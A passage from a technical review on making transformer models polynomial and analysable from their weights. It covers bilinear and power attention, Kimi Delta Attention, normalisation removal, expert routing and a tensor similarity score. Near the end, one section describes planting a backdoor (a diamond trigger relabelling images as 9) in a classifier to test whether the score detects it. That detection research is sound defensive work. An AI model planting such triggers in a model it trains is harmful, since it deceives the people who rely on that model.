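The saving comes with a limit on which attention patterns a head can produce. Before the causal mask, the n × n table of weights from a bilinear head has rank (the number of independent rows) at most dₕ², whereas the table from a softmax head can have rank n. The running total therefore has room for only dₕ² independent keys. With more keys than that, reading out one token's value also brings in parts of others.

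This limit matters only when n exceeds dₕ², which is also when reordering saves arithmetic. At shorter lengths, bilinear attention loses no rank but needs at least as much arithmetic.

Low-degree polynomials also spread attention more widely than softmax does. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 8, and 1,000 irrelevant tokens have random scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table shows the relevant token's approximate share of the total weight.

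| Weight given to a score s | Relevant token's share | Share if every score doubles |
|---|---|---|
| s² | 6% | 6% |
| s⁴ | 58% | 58% |
| s⁶ | 95% | 95% |
| exp(s) | 64% | 99.9% |

Making the queries longer can sharpen the pattern of a softmax head but not of a head that uses a fixed power, because doubling every score in the latter multiplies all the weights by the same number. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes how power attention that divides by the total approaches a uniform pattern at very low degree and selects only the top-scoring token at very high degree. A low-degree head can still focus if training makes irrelevant keys nearly perpendicular to the query, but the number of dimensions limits how many keys it can suppress this way. In an untied head, the weights on irrelevant keys have mixed signs and partly cancel.

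Dense patterns also make the head harder to read, because its output is then a sum of contributions from many tokens.

### Riggs's 500-million-parameter models

Riggs ran the most direct test of replacing both the MLP and attention, training four language models of about 500 million parameters on FineWeb, one for each combination of a SwiGLU or bilinear MLP with softmax or bilinear attention. Riggs used an older version of modded-nanoGPT, public code for training small GPT-style models quickly, and compared how many batches each model needed to reach a loss of 3.0.

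Changing the MLP made almost no difference, while changing the attention had a small negative effect. The full tensor version needed about 4% more batches. Removing φ didn't appear to do more damage when softmax was also removed. The test is imperfect because the models still normalise the residual stream and the queries and keys, and these operations aren't polynomial.

The 4% figure probably understates the extra computation that bilinear attention needs. The second set of query and key matrices gives the models about 10% more parameters, so if the arithmetic per token rises in proportion, 4% more batches means about 14% more computation. Riggs tried differential attention as a fairer baseline, because it is a published softmax design that also has two sets of queries and keys. Its inventors report that it needs about 36% fewer tokens than ordinary attention, but it did about 100% worse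 in Riggs's test. Riggs suspects a problem with the scale, settings or code, so the comparison has no reliable control for the extra parameters.

The 4% also doesn't refer to training time. Softmax attention ran much faster per step because it used an optimised GPU program and bilinear attention didn't. Riggs treated the two as equally fast, reasoning that bilinear attention could have an optimised program too.

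In earlier runs at about the size of GPT-2 Small, the tensor versions did much worse. Riggs thinks this is more likely because the code's settings were tuned for softmax attention at that size than because the gap closes with scale. If so, neither size is a fair test of the gap, and the tensor versions might improve with settings tuned for them.

Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax. The optimistic end rests partly on the idea that better polynomial designs may exist, since only the tied version is simpler than this one. The post reports one model of each kind and no scaling laws, so it doesn't show how much of the 4% gap is chance or how the gap changes in larger models. All the experiments together cost about $500, so repeating the four runs with several random seeds would be cheap.

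Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a smaller model with a purer form of bilinear attention. It has two attention layers, no MLPs and 2.9 million parameters. Its training data was about 3.9 billion tokens from The Pile, a large text collection. Its only normalisation is division by a single number just before the final prediction. The model trained successfully, but they don't compare its loss with that of a softmax model.

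### Power attention in larger models

Other groups have tested squared scores in larger models and on longer texts, mainly to reduce the compute that long texts need. Mongaras and Larson replaced the attention in the Llama 2 architecture with a simplified form of Mamba-2 that squares the query-key product. At about 300 and 700 million parameters, its test loss on FineWeb was nearly as low as softmax's, with texts of 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. It also did slightly better than softmax at finding a password hidden in a long text. The head dimension was 64, which gives 2,080 distinct products in each head's list, and the rank limit did no obvious harm even when texts had about four times that many tokens.

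Their model isn't polynomial, however, because it divides by the total weight and multiplies each weight by a decay factor for every token in between. Each factor is exp(−softplus(a)), which equals sigmoid(−a). This decay made a large difference in an earlier test on plain linear attention, which uses unsquared scores.

| Added to linear attention, about 300M parameters | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.13 |
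| Convolution over two tokens | 2.93 |
| Decay | 2.88 |
| Both | 2.77 |

The convolution mixes each query, key and value with those of the previous token. It is linear, so a tensor transformer could use it without raising the polynomial's degree. A tensor transformer couldn't use the decay, because it depends on the text through a sigmoid, which isn't a polynomial. It could use a decay rate that depended only on the distance between tokens, but that rate couldn't respond to the text.

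The models Gelada and colleagues trained also had gates and a division. In training on texts of 65,536 tokens, squared power attention reached a lower loss than softmax for the same computation. Gelada and colleagues caution that training on such long texts was far from the best use of computation on their data. They expect softmax to overtake power attention with enough training because softmax stores more about the past.

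Dividing by the total weight complicates the analysis less than softmax does. Apart from the gates, the output is one polynomial divided by another, and the divisor is a single number for each head and position. As with PolyNorm, an analyst can hold that number fixed for a given token and treat the rest as a polynomial.

Polynomial attention may fall furthest behind softmax on retrieval. In *Learnable Low-Rank Polynomial Sketch for Effective Linear Attention*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) multiply two learned projections of each query together, and do the same for each key, much as a bilinear MLP does with its input. The table compares their one-billion-parameter model with a softmax model of the same size.

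| Task | Softmax accuracy | Polynomial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of six tasks, mostly commonsense reasoning | 45.0% | 45.9% |
| SQuAD, reading comprehension | 35.8% | 36.4% |
| SWDE, extracting facts from web pages | 68.7% | 48.0% |
| FDA, extracting facts from long documents | 68.8% | 26.3% |

The polynomial model's whole deficit comes from the two extraction tasks, where it does worse despite having some extra training and using softmax attention within a short window. This seems to conflict with Mongaras and Larson's password test. One plausible reason is that Qin and colleagues' model has less memory. In their speed tests, they use lists of 256 products per head, about an eighth as many as Mongaras and Larson. The two studies also differ in tasks and training data, so this explanation needs a direct test.

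The largest example is Manifest AI's *Brumby-14b-base*, a 14-billion-parameter model that uses power retention layers in place of all its attention layers. It scores 0.89 on ARC (science questions) and 0.88 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Qwen3-14B-Base, a softmax model of the same size, scores 0.94 and 0.84. These scores show that a capable model doesn't need softmax attention, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new layers from other differences in training.

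### Linear attention in Kimi K3

Some deployed models have replaced most of their softmax attention to save memory and time on long texts. Moonshot AI lists 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers as Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) and the other 24 as gated multi-head latent attention, a form of softmax attention that compresses the stored keys and values. According to SGLang, a software project for running language models, a group of three KDA layers and one softmax layer repeats 23 times, followed by a final softmax layer.

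According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, K3.1 Pro keeps the 69 KDA layers and changes the other 24 to sparse attention, in which a learned component picks up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query. This change makes those 24 layers no easier to write as polynomials, because picking positions adds hard thresholds. GLM-5.3-Flash, another open-weight model, also uses KDA.

KDA comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*. Each head keeps a matrix S that acts as a memory, so that multiplying Sᵀ by a key gives back the value stored under it. SemiAnalysis sets out the steps for each new token t, which in slightly different notation are:

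1. Decay the memory: S̄ = diag(aₜ)Sₜ₋₁
2. Correct it: Sₜ = S̄ + bₜkₜ(vₜ − S̄ᵀkₜ)ᵀ
3. Read from it: oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ

The vector aₜ sets how much of each row of the memory the head keeps. The number bₜ sets how far the head moves the stored value towards the new one. For example, suppose the values are single numbers, the memory is (3, 1) and aₜ = (0.5, 1). After decay, the memory is (1.5, 1), so the stored value for the key (1, 0) is 1.5. If the new value is 2 and bₜ = 0.8, the head adds 0.8 × (2 − 1.5) = 0.4 to the first entry, and the memory becomes (1.9, 1).

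*Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out that KDA becomes an earlier design, Gated DeltaNet, if every entry of aₜ is the same. *SWGDN* (2026) notes that in both designs bₜ controls both erasing and writing, so a head can't adjust them separately.

The three steps use only multiplication and addition, but several of the quantities that go into them are not polynomials of the layer's input.

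| Part of KDA | Operation | Polynomial? |
|---|---|---|
| Short convolution | Weighted sum over a few recent tokens | Yes |
| Activation on queries, keys and values | Swish | No |
| Query and key normalisation | Division by the vector's length | No |
| Decay aₜ and correction strength bₜ | Smooth gates between 0 and 1 | No |
| Memory update and reading | Multiplication and addition | Yes, given the parts above |
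| Output normalisation | Division by the output's size | No |
| Output gate | Multiplication by a sigmoid | No |

Some of these parts seem removable with little effect on performance. In *Kimi Linear*'s ablation, removing the output gate raised validation perplexity only from 5.65 to 5.67. In the simplified Mamba-2 of Mongaras and Larson, adding swish after the convolution left the test loss at 2.76. Removing the decay would probably hurt performance more, since it had a large effect in their other tests.

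Even with every gate replaced by a linear function, and the swish and divisions removed, KDA would be a much more complicated polynomial than bilinear attention. Combining the first two steps gives

Sₜ = (I − bₜkₜkₜᵀ)diag(aₜ)Sₜ₋₁ + bₜkₜvₜᵀ

Each new token multiplies the old memory by four more factors that depend on that token: aₜ, bₜ, and kₜ twice. After 1,000 tokens, the output would have a degree of about 4,000, whereas bilinear attention has degree 5 at any length. An early token's contribution also depends on every later token, so an analyst couldn't study tokens in pairs. Dropping the correction and using fixed decay rates would remove this problem. But *Kimi Linear* reports that Mamba-2, which has decay but no correction, failed all three of the paper's synthetic memory tests.

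In one respect, KDA is harder to analyse from its weights than softmax attention. In an ordinary softmax head, a single matrix product describes what the head moves between positions, but KDA has no such product because it applies swish to the values.

KDA's advantage over bilinear attention is that it needs less memory. With a head dimension of 128, as in *Kimi Linear*, a KDA head stores 128² numbers and a bilinear head stores 128³. According to SGLang, K3's KDA memory takes up about 54 MB per request on each GPU. If K3 uses the same head dimension, bilinear attention in its 69 KDA layers would need 128 times as much, or about 7 GB. Smaller heads would reduce this but also lower the rank limit.

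The remaining softmax layers also seem to improve performance. In *Kimi Linear*, the best mix had three KDA layers for every softmax layer. At fifteen to one, validation perplexity rose to 5.82, worse than the 5.77 of a model with softmax attention throughout. The paper keeps some softmax layers because retrieval from long texts is still the main weakness of linear attention alone. A fully polynomial version of K3 would also have to replace its 24 softmax layers, which the model relies on most for finding exact details.

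## Normalisation and expert routing

A model with bilinear MLPs and bilinear attention still isn't a polynomial, because it normalises the residual stream before each layer, which takes a division and a square root. If it is a mixture of experts, it also picks a few experts for each token, which is a discrete choice.

### Normalising the input of a bilinear layer

Nearly all large language models use RMSNorm or LayerNorm. RMSNorm divides a vector x with d entries by its root mean square r(x), then multiplies each entry by a learned gain in γ:

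RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/r(x), where r(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d + ε)

The tiny constant ε only prevents division by zero. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries before dividing and adds a bias at the end. Heimersheim (2024) points out in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* that the subtraction, gains and biases all merge into neighbouring matrices. Both normalisations therefore present the same obstacle, which is division by the square root of a quadratic.

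Normalisation is a small obstacle for a single bilinear layer without biases. Doubling the input quadruples the output, so B(x/r) = B(x)/r², where r² is the mean square of x and needs no square root. Normalisation therefore leaves the eigenvectors of every interaction matrix unchanged and multiplies all the eigenvalues by the same positive number. *Flash normalization* (2024), a paper on running RMSNorm more efficiently, uses the same scaling to move the division to the end of the layer. With SwiGLU, the hidden entry is swish(z/r)·u/r, and only the division of u by r can be moved.

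The difficulty starts when the layer adds its output to the residual stream, giving x + B(x)/r². Suppose x has two entries and the layer adds x₁x₂/r² to the second. The input (3, 1) has a mean square of 5, so the result is (3, 1.6). The input (6, 2) has a mean square of 20, so the result is (6, 2.6). The layer adds 0.6 both times, although the second input is twice as long. The two results therefore point in different directions, and the next layer receives different inputs even after normalisation.

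Dropping the normalisation doesn't restore proportionality, because doubling x in x + B(x) doubles the first term and quadruples the second. Inside one bilinear layer without biases, a direction affects the same later components in the same ratios whatever its length. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* describes tensor networks as scale-invariant in this sense, but the property doesn't hold across a residual connection.

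Everything in the stream contributes to r, but researchers often record its value for a given token and treat it as a constant. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error this causes in GPT-2 Small. They estimated each attention head's direct effect on the score of the correct next token with the final divisor held fixed, then removed the head's output and recalculated the divisor. The two estimates differed by 49% of the average effect.

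### Whether RMSNorm is a tensor network

Riggs kept RMSNorm in the 500-million-parameter models and wrote in a comment under the post that it "can be treated as a tensor network as well", without giving the derivation. Taken literally, this can't be right, since a tensor network of the usual kind computes a polynomial. A weaker version does hold for a stack of bilinear MLPs. Writing m(x) for r(x)², the stream after one layer is

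x + B(x)/m(x) = (m(x)x + B(x))/m(x)

The numerator and the denominator are both polynomials. Each later layer preserves this form, so an analyst can track a polynomial vector and a polynomial divisor through the layers and write each as a tensor network. But with normalisation, the degree of the numerator triples with each layer instead of doubling, and after 32 layers it is about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ rather than about 4 × 10⁹. Biases bring the square root back because they add terms linear in x/r.

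Bilinear attention also brings back the square root. Each token's contribution contains two factors of the current vector xᵢ and three of the earlier vector xⱼ, so normalisation divides it by rᵢ²rⱼ³. The odd power of rⱼ leaves a square root, which can't be factored out of the sum because rⱼ differs between tokens. Leaving the values unnormalised would reduce the divisor to rᵢ²rⱼ², which has no root.

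Some of the tools for polynomials don't work on a ratio of polynomials, even an exact one. The similarity score of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues relies on averages of polynomials over Gaussian inputs, and their formulas for these averages don't cover ratios. One could still test whether two normalised MLP stacks are exactly equal by cross-multiplying and comparing the resulting polynomials, though these would have an even higher degree.

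### Removing normalisation from trained models

If every r(x) were a constant, the division would merge into the next matrix, which would solve the problem. Heimersheim tried this on GPT-2 Small, replacing each LayerNorm's divisor with its average over a few prompts. Replacing all the divisors at once broke the model irreparably, but replacing them one layer at a time, with further training in between, worked. The process took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU.

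The final model had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, compared with 2.966 for a control that kept LayerNorm and had the same further training. On The Pile, the gap was 0.05, which Heimersheim estimates is equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters.

Baroni and colleagues extended the method to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They added a penalty that encourages the vectors at different positions to have similar sizes. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, instead faded out many normalisations together by lowering a shared number g from 1 to 0 in

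g·x/r(x) + (1 − g)·c·x

where c is a constant and the learned gains are left out. This resembles lowering β to remove swish. The table gives losses on OpenWebText after fine-tuning.

| Model | LayerNorm kept | All removed, Baroni and colleagues | All but the last removed, Kanavalau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 |
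| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 |

The increases are small, between 0.004 and 0.067, but Baroni and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning doesn't close the gap. Their models also became overconfident. Very few sequences raised the XL model's average loss on The Pile to 130, although its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. An evaluation on OpenWebText alone would not have revealed this failure.

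Kanavalau and colleagues trace the overconfidence to the removal of the last normalisation. With that normalisation in place, the model can't lower its loss by making the final vector longer. Without it, a longer vector makes the prediction more confident and lowers the loss whenever the correct token already has the highest score, so training keeps lengthening the vector. A penalty that held the vector near a fixed length kept the fully normalisation-free XL model's loss on The Pile at 2.65, compared with 2.47 for the control.

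Keeping the last normalisation probably makes sense for weight-based analysis. It multiplies all the token scores by one positive number, which changes the model's confidence but not the order of its predictions, and everything before it can still be a polynomial.

Removing LayerNorm eliminated the 49% error in the heads' direct effects, but it did not make attribution patching more accurate. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping activations between two prompts, and other nonlinearities presumably cause most of its error.

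### Whether removal works with gated MLPs

GPT-2 has ungated MLPs, and there is good reason to doubt that these results carry over to gated ones. An ungated GELU or ReLU layer has a global Lipschitz constant, a number K such that moving the input by a distance d moves the output by at most Kd. A bilinear or SwiGLU layer has no such constant, because its hidden entries grow quadratically and so become steeper as the input grows.

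When a vector is ten times the usual length, real normalisation still produces an output of ordinary size, but a fixed divisor makes an ungated layer's output roughly ten times too large and can make a gated layer's a hundred times too large. The next gated layer can then square the excess again. Such vectors occur in the GPT-2 Medium models with LayerNorm, where the vector at the first position grows to a length of about 3,600, close to ten times the length at other positions. Heimersheim had to give the first position its own divisor and remove it gradually. In the LayerNorm-free Medium model, the length of the first vector stays between about 300 and 500.

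The missing Lipschitz constant can't by itself rule out removing normalisation, though. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that ordinary dot-product attention doesn't have one either, and GPT-2 still worked after its normalisation was removed and its attention left intact. But attention is only a partial counterexample, because softmax attention outputs a weighted average of the value vectors, which can't be longer than the longest of them, and a gated MLP has no comparable limit.

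In a direct test, Kanavalau and colleagues trained small SwiGLU models with RMSNorm on TinyStories and faded out the normalisation during pretraining, using six random seeds for each model size.

| Parameters | RMSNorm kept | All but the last removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 2.154 | 2.185 | 2.193 |
| 3M | 1.756 | 1.783 | 1.787 |
| 9M | 1.462 | 1.484 | 1.484 |
| 30M | 1.277 | 1.286 | 1.287 |

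At 30 million parameters, removing all but the last normalisation raised the loss by 0.7%, half the percentage increase at the smaller sizes. Removing every normalisation was less reliable, and the average at 9 million parameters excludes one bad run. So normalisation can be removed from models with gated MLPs, at least when they have eight layers and are trained on simple text. Kanavalau and colleagues say they haven't tested the large outliers seen in modern language models, which should cause the most trouble for a gated layer. Models may also depend on some of these outliers to control the scale of everything else through normalisation.

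*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removed all 25 normalisations from a GPT-2-sized model whose softmax had already been replaced by sparsemax, a piecewise alternative that can give tokens a weight of exactly zero. The loss rose by only 0.0087 relative to the model before 1.3 billion tokens of further training, but that training may hide part of the increase caused by the removal. This model's MLPs are ungated too, so we still have no result for removing normalisation from a gated model with more than 30 million parameters.

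### Replacing normalisation with tanh

Some research on "normalisation-free" transformers is less helpful here than it sounds. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) replaces each normalisation with Dynamic Tanh (DyT), which applies γ·tanh(αx) + β to each entry of x separately. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) uses the similarly shaped error function, erf(αx + s), and reports better results than LayerNorm, RMSNorm and DyT in several domains.

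Neither function is a polynomial, and both are harder to analyse than RMSNorm. An analyst can hold RMSNorm's single divisor fixed for a given token, which makes the operation linear. DyT multiplies each entry by its own factor, tanh(αx)/x, so a vector with 4,096 entries needs 4,096 fixed numbers instead of one. These factors also change the vector's direction, which changes the eigenvectors of the interaction matrices.

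DyT can also be unstable with gated MLPs. Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, trained six Llama-style models of about 89 million parameters with DyT, and two never improved much on their starting loss. In a follow-up test, replacing SwiGLU with an ungated GELU layer let all three runs train normally. Changing the position embeddings or the grouping of attention heads still left two of three runs failing. Verma attributes the failures to the multiplication in SwiGLU, which produces larger activations that push tanh into its flat region. However, all these runs used far less data than a model of that size would normally get. The original DyT work reported results on par with normalisation in large Llama models.

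*LENS* (Liu, Ullah and Kumar, 2026) replaces normalisation with a(x)·xᵢ + b(x), where a small ReLU network with 32 hidden entries computes the two numbers a and b from the whole vector. In an image classifier, this lowered accuracy only from 80.3% to 80.2%. The replacement was designed to make hardware cheaper, but it is also slightly easier to analyse. Since a and b are piecewise linear, it is piecewise quadratic, which puts it in grade two. *LENS* also keeps a between 0.05 and 12. Removing this limit and replacing the ReLU network with a bilinear one would give an exact polynomial, but its output could then grow with the cube of the input.

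### Query-key normalisation

Many models normalise queries and keys a second time inside each attention head. In Loshchilov and Ginsburg's nGPT, the head divides each query and key by its length and multiplies the entries by learned scales. Without those scales, the score is the cosine of the angle between the query and the key, so large activations can't inflate the score.

This makes the earlier RMSNorm redundant for queries and keys. Doubling x doubles q, and dividing by the length of q cancels the change. *Flash normalization* uses this cancellation to skip a calculation. RMSNorm then matters only for the values, but the new divisors are worse. In bilinear attention, the weight becomes

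(q·k)(q′·k′)/(|q||k||q′||k′|)

Each of the four lengths is the square root of a different quadratic in x. The tied version, with q = q′ and k = k′, has no square roots because its weight is (q·k)²/(|q|²|k|²), a ratio of polynomials.

The 500-million-parameter tensor transformer kept query-key normalisation. Riggs concedes that this part isn't a tensor network, but describes it as a small portion of the model. It has few parameters, but it affects every attention weight. One of the models Riggs released has 18 layers and 9 heads per layer. A bilinear-attention model of that shape has 648 query and key lengths per token, compared with 37 RMSNorm divisors. GPT-2 has no query-key normalisation, so the GPT-2 experiments don't show how much removing it would hurt performance.

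Developers have reasons to use more normalisation. Loshchilov and Ginsburg report that their 30-billion-parameter nGPT model needed about half as many training tokens as a standard model of the same architecture to reach the same validation loss. The recipe also changes the optimiser and learning-rate schedule, so normalisation may not account for all of the improvement. Normalising the weight vectors doesn't complicate analysis, because they are constants once training ends, but normalising the activations does, because they vary with the input.

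### Choosing experts

In a mixture of experts, a router gives each expert a score, usually by multiplying the token's vector by a matrix. The layer runs only the k highest-scoring experts and adds up their outputs, weighted by a function of the scores. Even if every expert is bilinear, the model follows a different formula for each set of selected experts.

Moonshot AI lists 896 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer of Kimi K3, of which the router selects 16 for each token. The number of possible selections is

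896!/(16! × 880!) ≈ 7.2 × 10³³

Each of K3's 92 expert-routing layers has 7.2 × 10³³ possible selections of experts, which gives about 10³¹¹⁵ combinations across the layers for a single token. A sample of a billion tokens can include at most a billion of the selections in one layer, so testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

The number of possible selections overstates the difficulty of analysing a single layer, because the selected experts' outputs add up and so their interaction matrices do too. To find how a layer affects a given output direction, an analyst needs 898 matrices: one for each of the 896 routed experts and one for each of the two shared experts that run on every token. A weighted sum of these matrices describes any selection. The weights usually come from a sigmoid or softmax, but there are only 16 per token and the analyst can hold them fixed.

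Routing also creates far fewer regions than a thresholded activation. One ReLU or squared-ReLU layer with 3,072 hidden entries, the width of a single K3 expert, has up to 2³⁰⁷² on-off patterns, or about 10⁹²⁵. If the router has no biases, normalisation doesn't complicate the choice of experts, because dividing x by a positive number leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

The number of expert combinations grows quickly when the analysis covers several layers. Following a computation through two layers means picking one expert in each, which gives about 800,000 pairs, and three layers give about 720 million triples. Only 256 of the pairs and 4,096 of the triples are active for a given token, so an analyst can still explain what the model did on a particular text, but a claim about every possible input has to cover all the combinations.

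Routing, unlike ReLU, can also make the output jump. A ReLU entry is zero at its threshold, so its contribution grows gradually from there, but an expert enters the top 16 with a weight well above zero when its score overtakes another's. A tiny error in approximating one layer can therefore change which experts run in the next. The claim that routing reduces tractability only slightly is fair for one layer at a time or for a known text, but much weaker for guarantees.

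### Experts with a single linear neuron

If routing is already a nonlinearity, the experts may not need one of their own. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, takes this to the extreme with a layer called sgatlin, in which every expert is a single neuron with no activation function:

output = Σᵢ gᵢ(x)(wᵢ·x)dᵢ

The sum runs over the eight neurons with the highest scores, wᵢ and dᵢ are neuron i's input and output vectors, and gᵢ(x) is its score. The full layer adds up several such groups, called channels. To score a large pool with little compute, the router calculates two short lists of numbers, and each neuron's score is the sum of one number from each list. For a pool of a million neurons, the two lists contain only 2,000 numbers in total.

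Schug describes the layer as linear once the scores are known. The scores are also linear in x, so each term is a product of two linear functions of the input, the same form as the bilinear hidden entry zu. Sgatlin is therefore a bilinear layer that selects eight hidden entries in each channel and switches off the rest. For a fixed selection, each channel's interaction matrix has at most 16 non-zero eigenvalues.

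Schug compared sgatlin with GELU and SwiGLU MLPs and two kinds of mixture of experts, training models of up to 4 billion parameters with equal compute. Sgatlin was competitive at all four compute budgets and outperformed the dense MLPs, and its largest models used less than 0.1% of their MLP parameters per token. Adding an activation function to the neurons made the 1.2-billion-parameter model worse.

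| Activation on each neuron | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 18.19 |
| Swish | 20.64 |
| GELU | 20.84 |
| ReLU | 21.09 |

The advantage of no activation over swish corresponds to a difference in loss of about 0.13. The gaps between bilinear and SwiGLU layers in dense models are several times smaller and favour SwiGLU. A gated product seems to work well without the activation φ when something else can switch entries off.

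But the largest budget was 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, and TinyLlama's pretraining took roughly 3,000 times as many. Training also takes longer for the same number of operations when they are spread over scattered single neurons, because current chips run large dense matrix products much more efficiently.

For the interpretability results, Schug recorded which neurons the router selected for each token in a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, then compared the selections. The router selected similar neurons for different characters' names and, after the second layer, for names and pronouns. The selection for "dog" resembled those for other animals, but the nearest matches for "wore" had no obvious connection to it. In sentences such as "The turtle was slow", swapping in the selections and scores from a different noun shifted the prediction towards the adjective that fits that noun.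 The effect was moderate, and it was stronger when the swap was made at the noun than at the word just before the prediction.

These findings required running the model on text, but not a sparse autoencoder or any other replacement model. Schug notes that once the scores, attention patterns and normalisation divisors are fixed, everything before the final softmax is a single affine map (a matrix product plus a constant). The map is exact for the input that produced those values, but generally differs for other inputs.

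## Checking whether the whole network has become readable

Suppose a team makes every change described so far, so that its transformer has bilinear MLPs, bilinear attention and no normalisation except one division just before the prediction. Everything up to that division is a polynomial, and a computer can calculate facts about it exactly from the weights. This makes the network algebraically tractable, but people may still not understand it. Understanding it would take an account that is much shorter than the weights and still predicts what the network does.

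### How fast the polynomial grows

A stack of L bilinear layers is a polynomial of degree 2ᴸ, because each layer doubles the degree. A polynomial of degree n in d variables has up to (d + n)!/(d!·n!) coefficients, including those of the lower-degree terms. The table applies this formula to a small network with biases and 10 inputs, where each layer has 20 hidden entries and 10 outputs.

| Layers | Degree | Coefficients per output | Weights in the network |
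|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 66 | 640 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,001 | 1,280 |
| 3 | 8 | 43,758 | 1,920 |
| 4 | 16 | 5,311,735 | 2,560 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,471,442,973 | 3,200 |

With five layers, 3,200 weights determine about 1.5 billion coefficients for each output.

Attention makes the degree grow faster. A bilinear attention layer has degree 5, so a block with attention and an MLP multiplies the degree by 10. A tensor transformer with 12 blocks, the same number as GPT-2 Small, is a polynomial of degree one trillion.

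### Comparing two networks without expanding them

Some questions about polynomial networks can be answered exactly without writing out the coefficients. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compare two networks by the cosine similarity of their coefficients, which is the inner product of the two lists of coefficients divided by the product of their norms. They calculate the inner product one layer at a time, using a method from Dooms and colleagues.

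The method needs only one rule. If a hidden entry in one network multiplies p by q, and a hidden entry in the other multiplies p′ by q′, their inner product is

½(⟨p, p′⟩⟨q, q′⟩ + ⟨p, q′⟩⟨q, p′⟩)

The inner products at one layer are therefore enough to find those at the next. A Gram matrix C stores them, with a row for each output of the first network's layer and a column for each output of the second's. The calculation has four steps:

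1. Set C to the identity matrix, because both networks have the same inputs.
2. Compute E = ½[(GCG′ᵀ) ⊙ (UCU′ᵀ) + (GCU′ᵀ) ⊙ (UCG′ᵀ)], where the primes mark the second network's matrices.
3. Replace C with DED′ᵀ, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for each further layer.
4. Add up the diagonal entries of the final C.

Each layer takes a handful of matrix products, so the cost grows only in proportion to the depth.

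For example, one layer computes x₁x₂ with a single hidden entry, and another computes ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)² with two. The functions are identical, but the weight matrices have different shapes and can't be compared entry by entry. The method gives an inner product of ½ between the two layers and ½ between each layer and itself, so the similarity is 1.

With more than one layer, the method can fail to recognise identical functions. For example, one network might compute x₁²x₂² by squaring x₁ and x₂ separately and multiplying the results, while another computes x₁x₂ and then squares it. By the rule above, x₁² and x₂² both have an inner product of zero with x₁x₂, so C is zero after the first layer and the similarity is 0.

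This happens because the method symmetrises each layer separately. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues chose this to avoid building the full tensor that symmetrising the whole polynomial would require. A score of 1 still proves that two deep networks compute the same function up to a positive factor, but a low score doesn't prove that they differ.

### What the score means for Gaussian inputs

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also weight the coefficients so that the inner product equals an average over random inputs. Suppose two single bilinear layers have interaction matrices Q and P for the same output, and the entries of x are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

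average of (xᵀQx)(xᵀPx) = 2 tr(QP) + tr(Q)·tr(P)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Dividing by the corresponding sizes of Q and P gives a score between −1 and 1. The functions x₁² and x₂² score ⅓, although they depend on different inputs, because neither is ever negative. A moderate score is therefore weak evidence that two networks work in the same way.

A Gaussian gives every direction equal weight, whereas the vectors that text produces in a language model concentrate in some directions and rarely enter others. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested how much this matters using one-layer networks that find the second-largest of four numbers. They drew the numbers from nine distributions and compared the Gaussian score with the similarity of the networks' actual outputs. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight distributions, but fell to 0.61 for the ninth, in which the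 fourth number was always −10, because many of the weights then had no effect on the answer. Language models may be closer to the ninth case, since many combinations of features never occur in text.

### Testing the score on a backdoor

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues then tested whether the score could reveal a backdoor. They trained a one-layer bilinear classifier on SVHN, a dataset of digits from photographs of house numbers. In a later stage, they stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and relabelled those images as 9. The backdoor worked on 96% of attempts, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%.

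The comparison covers checkpoints from before and after this stage. "Separation" in the table is the average similarity between checkpoints from the same stage minus the average between checkpoints from different stages.

| What they compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
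| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity separates the two groups better than any other method that doesn't use the trigger, and it also points to the affected digit. However, it needs a clean earlier copy of the network for comparison, which someone who downloads a finished model may not have. Nor can it distinguish a backdoor from a harmless change. In another experiment, the score for 9 changed just as clearly when the researchers added or removed ordinary images of that digit. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown detection more thoroughly than attribution to particular components.

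They also applied the score, tensor similarity, to 101 checkpoints of their two-layer, attention-only language model. It showed several distinct periods with sharp transitions between them, while other similarity measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. The score is useful for finding when the model changed, but someone would still have to work out what it learned in each period.

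### Simplifying a three-layer network

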